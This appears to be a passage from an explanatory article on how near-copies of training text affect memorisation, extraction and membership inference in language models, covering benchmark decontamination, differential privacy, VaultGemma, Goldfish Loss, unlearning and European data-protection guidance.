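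Missed near-copies are a bigger problem for studies of text that a model has seen only once, because a few of them could account for the whole result. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) reported that models can retain complex passages for a long time after seeing them once. They used deduplicated data, and also ran a check that excluded passages sharing a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example. But they tested continuations of 64 tokens, and a near-copy with two well-placed token changes would share no run longer than 21 tokens, so the check could miss it.

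Two of the passages cited as examples of text seen once are a stock reply from a chat bot in an Ubuntu support channel and a blog's standard disclaimer. Both kinds of text usually circulate in many slightly different versions. The model may have memorised the passages from a single encounter, but exposure to near-copies is at least as plausible an explanation.

Common phrases are a separate source of error. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, point out that a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" just because the name is a common placeholder. They therefore count a continuation s as memorised only if it is likely after its original opening p and much less likely after other openings. The second condition is that

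P(s given p) / P(s)

exceeds a chosen threshold, where P(s) is the average probability of the continuation after openings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the passages that would previously have counted as memorised failed this test.

However, the method cannot separate the effects of exact copies from those of near-copies. A near-copy's opening is usually almost the same as the original's, and a random sample of openings is unlikely to include it. A passage that the model learned largely from near-copies would therefore still count as memorised.

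### Random insertion during pretraining

Random assignment can avoid this problem. For their Hubble models, Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many times to insert each test passage: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. The passages included book excerpts, biographies and benchmark questions. Together, the copies made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller training dataset, which had 100 billion tokens.

Before inserting the passages, the researchers removed 7,540 documents that matched them. Some near-copies may have remained, but that matters less here than in a study of natural duplicates. Because each passage's number of insertions was random, passages inserted 256 times should have no more natural near-copies on average than passages left out. A difference in memorisation between the two groups can therefore be attributed to the insertions.

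The same number of copies led to less memorisation in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion. Predicting memorisation therefore requires knowing how much other text the model saw, as well as the number of copies or near-copies in the dataset.

Hubble also suggests that related text may have only a small effect on memorisation. The researchers expected models to memorise passages from popular books better, since other documents are more likely to discuss those books. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter model and only a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models. This is a weak test of mosaic memory, because text about a book need not share its wording, and the researchers had removed documents that matched the inserted passages.

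### Defining what is in the training data

Near-copies also make it harder to say whether a text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues examined the common n-gram definition, which counts a text as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one run of n tokens with a document in the dataset. They randomly picked a few of the passages that models in their deletion experiment still completed, and searched the training data for near-copies. They found some for every passage they checked, and the n-gram filter had missed them all.

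A smaller n catches more near-copies but also more coincidental matches. The researchers conclude that no single value works for every purpose. They suggest membership tests could treat a group of similar texts as one unit. The paper was a spotlight at ICML in 2025.

Liu (2025) gives a legal example in the slides accompanying *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* An author sues a developer and gains access to 10 trillion tokens of training data, but must still decide what would count as finding their article there. Exact search and MinHash both depend on n-gram overlap, and comparing texts by meaning would take too much computation at that scale.

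### Benchmark decontamination

Developers face the same problem when they check whether benchmark questions appeared in a model's training data. They usually look for overlapping text and leave matching questions out of the score. Shilov and colleagues compare the matching rules used for several well-known models.

| Model | When a question counts as contaminated |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | It shares a run equivalent to about 25 tokens with the training data |
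| PaLM | At least 70 per cent of its 8-grams appear in the training data |
| GPT-4 | Any of three random 50-character excerpts appears in the training data |
| Llama 2 | More than 20 per cent of its tokens are in matching 10-grams, which may contain up to four mismatches |
| Llama 3 | Its overlap exceeds a threshold set where the model's performance diverges most |

Small edits can defeat several of these rules. A question of 100 words contains 93 runs of eight words, and four well-spaced changes leave 61 of them (66 per cent) intact, just under PaLM's limit. Llama 2's rule tolerates small changes better, and the group thinks Llama 3's approach may also work better than exact matching, but neither has been widely adopted.

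The evidence that near-copies inflate benchmark scores is less direct. The group bases its argument on the near-copies that survive a 20-token filter in SlimPajama, but these are copies of heavily repeated web text, not of test questions. In Hubble, a single exact copy of a question raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. But when Wei and colleagues added questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to the training data in one format and tested the models on them in another, the models did worse than on questions they had never seen. Near-copies that keep a question's wording and format are therefore the most likely to raise scores, while reworded or reformatted versions may not help and can even lower them.

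## What near-copies mean for privacy protection

Memorisation can harm people in two ways. Someone who already has a record can use a membership inference attack to learn that it was in the training data, which matters when membership itself is revealing, as with a clinic's patient notes. Someone who does not have the record may be able to extract it, usually by prompting the model with the record's opening so that it outputs the rest.

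Almost all of the Imperial group's results concern membership inference, which Shilov and colleagues chose partly because a defence that stops it also stops extraction. But a membership inference attack can show that a model was trained on a passage even if the model can't reproduce it, so the group tested extraction separately.

### Getting the text out

The group took GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, trained as in the replacement experiment, and prompted them with the first 50 or 75 tokens of each 100-token canary. The models generated the rest by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The researchers compared this output with the true ending using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short runs of words that two texts share. The table gives the mean score over 100 canaries.

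| Training data for each canary | 1.3B, 50-token prompt | 2.7B, 50-token prompt | 2.7B, 75-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Original and nine near-copies, 1 token replaced | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Original and nine near-copies, 5 replaced | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Original and nine near-copies, 10 replaced | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Original and nine near-copies, 20 replaced | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
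| Original and nine near-copies, 50 replaced | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| One copy | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

In the larger model with the shorter prompt, near-copies with ten replacements raised BLEU about 45 per cent as much as nine additional exact copies did. Shilov and colleagues conclude that near-copies contribute to extraction much as they do to membership inference. Near-copies increase both, but the sizes of the effects are hard to compare because the researchers did not measure BLEU for two to nine exact copies and so could not convert these scores into ρ.

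The canaries also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.20 around the mean of 0.17. With 100 canaries, the difference from a single copy is still clear in the larger model but less certain in the smaller one. When half the tokens were replaced, neither model did measurably better than after one copy.

The models rarely reproduced a canary in full. With the 50-token prompt, the larger model completed only 5 of the 100 canaries exactly after training on ten exact copies of each, and the smaller one completed 4. Yet the same ten copies gave a nearly perfect AUC in the larger model, which means an attacker could tell that almost any of these canaries had been in the training data.

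Counting exact completions of a single greedy output understates the risk, however. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how likely a model is to produce any continuation close to the original. For a 50-token ending z, they add up the probabilities of all continuations v within a Levenshtein distance of five tokens:

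risk = Σ P(v given the opening), over all v with distance(v, z) ≤ 5.

There are too many such continuations to check one by one, so the researchers keep only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and extend each with its 40 most probable next tokens. After the last step, they have up to 800 complete continuations and add up the probabilities of those that are close enough. This sum is a lower bound on the total probability because the search may have missed other close continuations. The researchers count a passage as extractable if the sum is at least 0.001.

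They applied this to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

| Share of passages extracted | Exact match | Up to five tokens different |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Any output, total probability at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Extraction rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended, so chance matches do not explain the rates on training text. The gap between exact and approximate extraction grew with model size. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that probabilities also distinguish between passages that give the same result on a yes-or-no test. An attacker would need about two attempts to extract a passage with a probability of 0.5, and about 500 for one with a probability of 0.002.

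Cooper and colleagues could extract 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from Llama 2 70B only when they allowed small differences, and 1,289 of these had no chance of appearing word for word under their sampling settings. Typical differences were in spelling or punctuation, such as a space after a dash. They suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book. That would fit mosaic memory, but they measured near-copies in the output and did not trace them to near-copies in the training data. Allowing small differences also suits novels better than personal records, because a wrong house number may make a leaked address useless, though a changed comma would not.

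### Deduplication and the regulators

Deduplication reduces both risks on average but gives no formal guarantee. It limits how often matching text appears, but not how much the remaining text can influence the model. A canary that GPT-Neo 1.3B was trained on only once still gave an AUC of 0.61. Near-copies add to the remaining risk, since a 50-token filter would leave thousands of them for a heavily repeated passage.

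Developers can also remove names, addresses and other identifiers before training. Shilov and colleagues note that the automatic tools for this make mistakes, that what counts as personal depends on context, and that models trained on the cleaned data remain vulnerable to privacy attacks. Confidential business information is even harder to remove, because it often doesn't name anyone.

European regulators ask for more evidence than either measure can provide. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its Opinion 28/2024 says that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant for any person in the training data. An average cannot show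 this for each person, so the five canaries that the model reproduced in full matter more than the mean BLEU score.

The EDPB's opinion lists design measures that regulators should examine, including the choice of sources, the filtering of irrelevant personal data and methods to reduce overfitting. It gives particular weight to privacy-preserving techniques, such as differential privacy, but does not name deduplication. The list is not exhaustive, and the EDPB does not treat any measure on it as conclusive.

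In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), France's data protection authority, CNIL, advises developers to remove both exact and near-copies from training data. It lists "exact or approximate repetitions" in that data among the signs that a model may have memorised personal data. CNIL had announced guidance on assessing models in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025). The advice is closer to the Imperial findings than a rule about exact copies alone would be, but it does not define how similar two texts must be.

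CNIL treats deduplication as a way to lower the risk, not as proof that a model is anonymous. A model may have memorised personal data even if its developer finds none of the warning signs, and in most cases CNIL expects the developer to test it with attacks. These tests are also limited, because a model that resists one type of attack may not resist another.

### Differential privacy and groups of related records

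Differential privacy does provide a formal guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, including a record can make any outcome at most e¹ (about 2.7) times as likely. An attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that a record was in the data can then become at most 73 per cent sure.

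The guarantee weakens when several records contain the same information. Suppose a dataset has k related records, and remove them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all of them can change it by a factor of up to

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

A differential privacy guarantee of ε for one record is only a guarantee of kε for a group of k near-copies. With ten near-copies, ε = 1 becomes 10, and the limit on how much their presence can multiply the probability of any output rises from about 2.7 to about 22,000. An attacker who began with even odds could become 99.995 per cent sure that the group was in the training data. These figures follow from the definition of differential privacy, not from the Imperial paper, whose experiments did not use it. They describe the worst case. The guarantee no longer rules out a serious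 leak, but one may not occur.

For example, Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for the larger Gemma 2 27B. The training method limits how far each sequence can shift the model at each step, and adds random noise to the combined change. If ten near-copies shift the model in almost the same way, their limited contributions can still add up.

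The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to the report, repeated sequences count as separate units, and sampling could include the same document up to seven times. If each of seven copies fell in its own sequence, ε for the group would be 14, and the factor e^ε would rise from about 7 to about 1.2 million, even before counting near-copies from other sources.

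In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially cannot provide a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but generally can if many sequences contain information about it. Language models are useful because they can provide such repeated information, but the guarantee does not distinguish a widely reported event from a home address copied across many web pages.

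Where developers know which data came from which user, Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit. This would cover ten drafts by the same person, but not versions of the same memo pasted in by ten colleagues, or web pages about one person by different authors. To protect these as a group, a developer would first have to find the related texts, which is already difficult in deduplication.

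The developers tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples, using 50-token prompts and 50-token endings. They found no memorisation, even when they counted endings that differed from the original by up to 10 per cent. The privacy protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. The developers compare its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

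The privacy guarantee is weakest for heavily repeated passages, and a random sample contains few of them. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. It completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B and 10.9 per cent for Gemma2-2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 per cent.

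This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers single sequences. The researchers had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check how often the passages occurred in it, and the model may have predicted some of them without memorising them. But in one case it completed a SHA1 hash, a string of seemingly random characters whose second half cannot be predicted from the first. The comparison with other models is less informative because VaultGemma is weaker in general and would probably complete fewer predictable passages as well.

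### Goldfish Loss and unlearning

Goldfish Loss leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training objective. The Apertus team tested it by adding passages from Project Gutenberg books to the training data up to 128 times. They gave the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models the opening of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. The overlap score, ROUGE-L, stayed at about 0.18, the same as for books the models had not seen.

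Of the 10,672 passages, 22 were exceptions, with a score of 0.7 or higher. All came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also occur many times elsewhere in the 15 trillion tokens of training data. *Apertus* traces the exceptions to small differences between copies of the same work. For example, the Gutenberg text has a line break about every 21 tokens, while a web page may break the lines elsewhere. One extra line break can change which tokens the method hides, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens hidden in another.

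This could quickly undo the protection. If the method hid a tenth of the tokens in each version, chosen independently, only 1 per cent of the tokens would be hidden in both of two versions, and 0.1 per cent in all of three. The team did not plant near-copies to test this explanation, and the famous works may also have occurred far more than 128 times. But exact copies would all have the same tokens hidden, so differences between versions are the more likely cause.

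Machine unlearning is meant to make a model forget training data it has already memorised, without the expense of retraining. A company might use it when someone asks for their data to be erased under the GDPR. Most methods need a list of passages to forget, and researchers usually test them on those same passages. Shilov and colleagues point out that the model may still remember a listed passage because of near-copies outside the list. They suggest that unlearning should work on groups of similar texts, but they did not test any unlearning method.

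The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues indirectly supports this. After they removed exact copies of passages from the training data and retrained their models, the models still completed about 40 per cent of those passages. Unlearning tries to match the result of such retraining, so even perfect unlearning of the listed text could leave a model able to reproduce it. A person asking for erasure would have to find every edited or reposted version, or rely on the developer to do so.

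### Imperial's warning about chatbots

The main example in Imperial College London's press release on the research is three colleagues who use a chatbot for the same confidential project. One asks it to improve an email summary, another to rewrite some slides, and a third to help draft talking points. Imperial warned that the model could memorise these prompts even though they would all pass deduplication filters. It also said that "partially modified or reworded" text can contribute nearly as much to memorisation as exact copies.

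The paper supports this for light edits but not for rewording. The press release's figure for text with 10 per cent of it modified, 60 to 80 per cent of an exact copy's effect, matches the paper's range for a Levenshtein distance of ten. Paraphrases had a ρ of only 0.13 to 0.34. An email, a set of slides and some talking points would probably share even less wording than paraphrases of a single passage, unless the colleagues pasted in the same paragraphs. The model might still learn a name or date that appears in every prompt, but the canary experiments did not measure that.

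A second example in the press release fits the evidence better. Someone who updates a tax document every month, or keeps refining the same project plan, may give a chatbot many versions that share most of their text. If a company trained a model on those conversations, each version could strengthen the model's memory of the shared text. The group did not test this either, since none of its experiments used chatbot conversations.

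The press release also said that passages with 1,000 exact copies had over 20,000 near-copies "that escape standard detection". That count is for SlimPajama before any passage-level deduplication, which would remove many of the closest near-copies.

Imperial advises users to "treat AI assistants like any other external service" and to think carefully before sharing anything they would not want a model to retain. This is sensible whether or not mosaic memory affects chatbots, because users lose control of confidential text the first time they send it. De Montjoye urged chief executives to adopt a comprehensive AI strategy, arguing that employees will use these tools with or without a formal policy.

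According to the press release, companies can run open models on their own computers or use providers whose contracts promise not to train on customers' data. Both options keep the data out of a provider's future models. A company that trains its own model on internal files still has to consider memorisation, because an employee might extract text from documents they have no permission to read.
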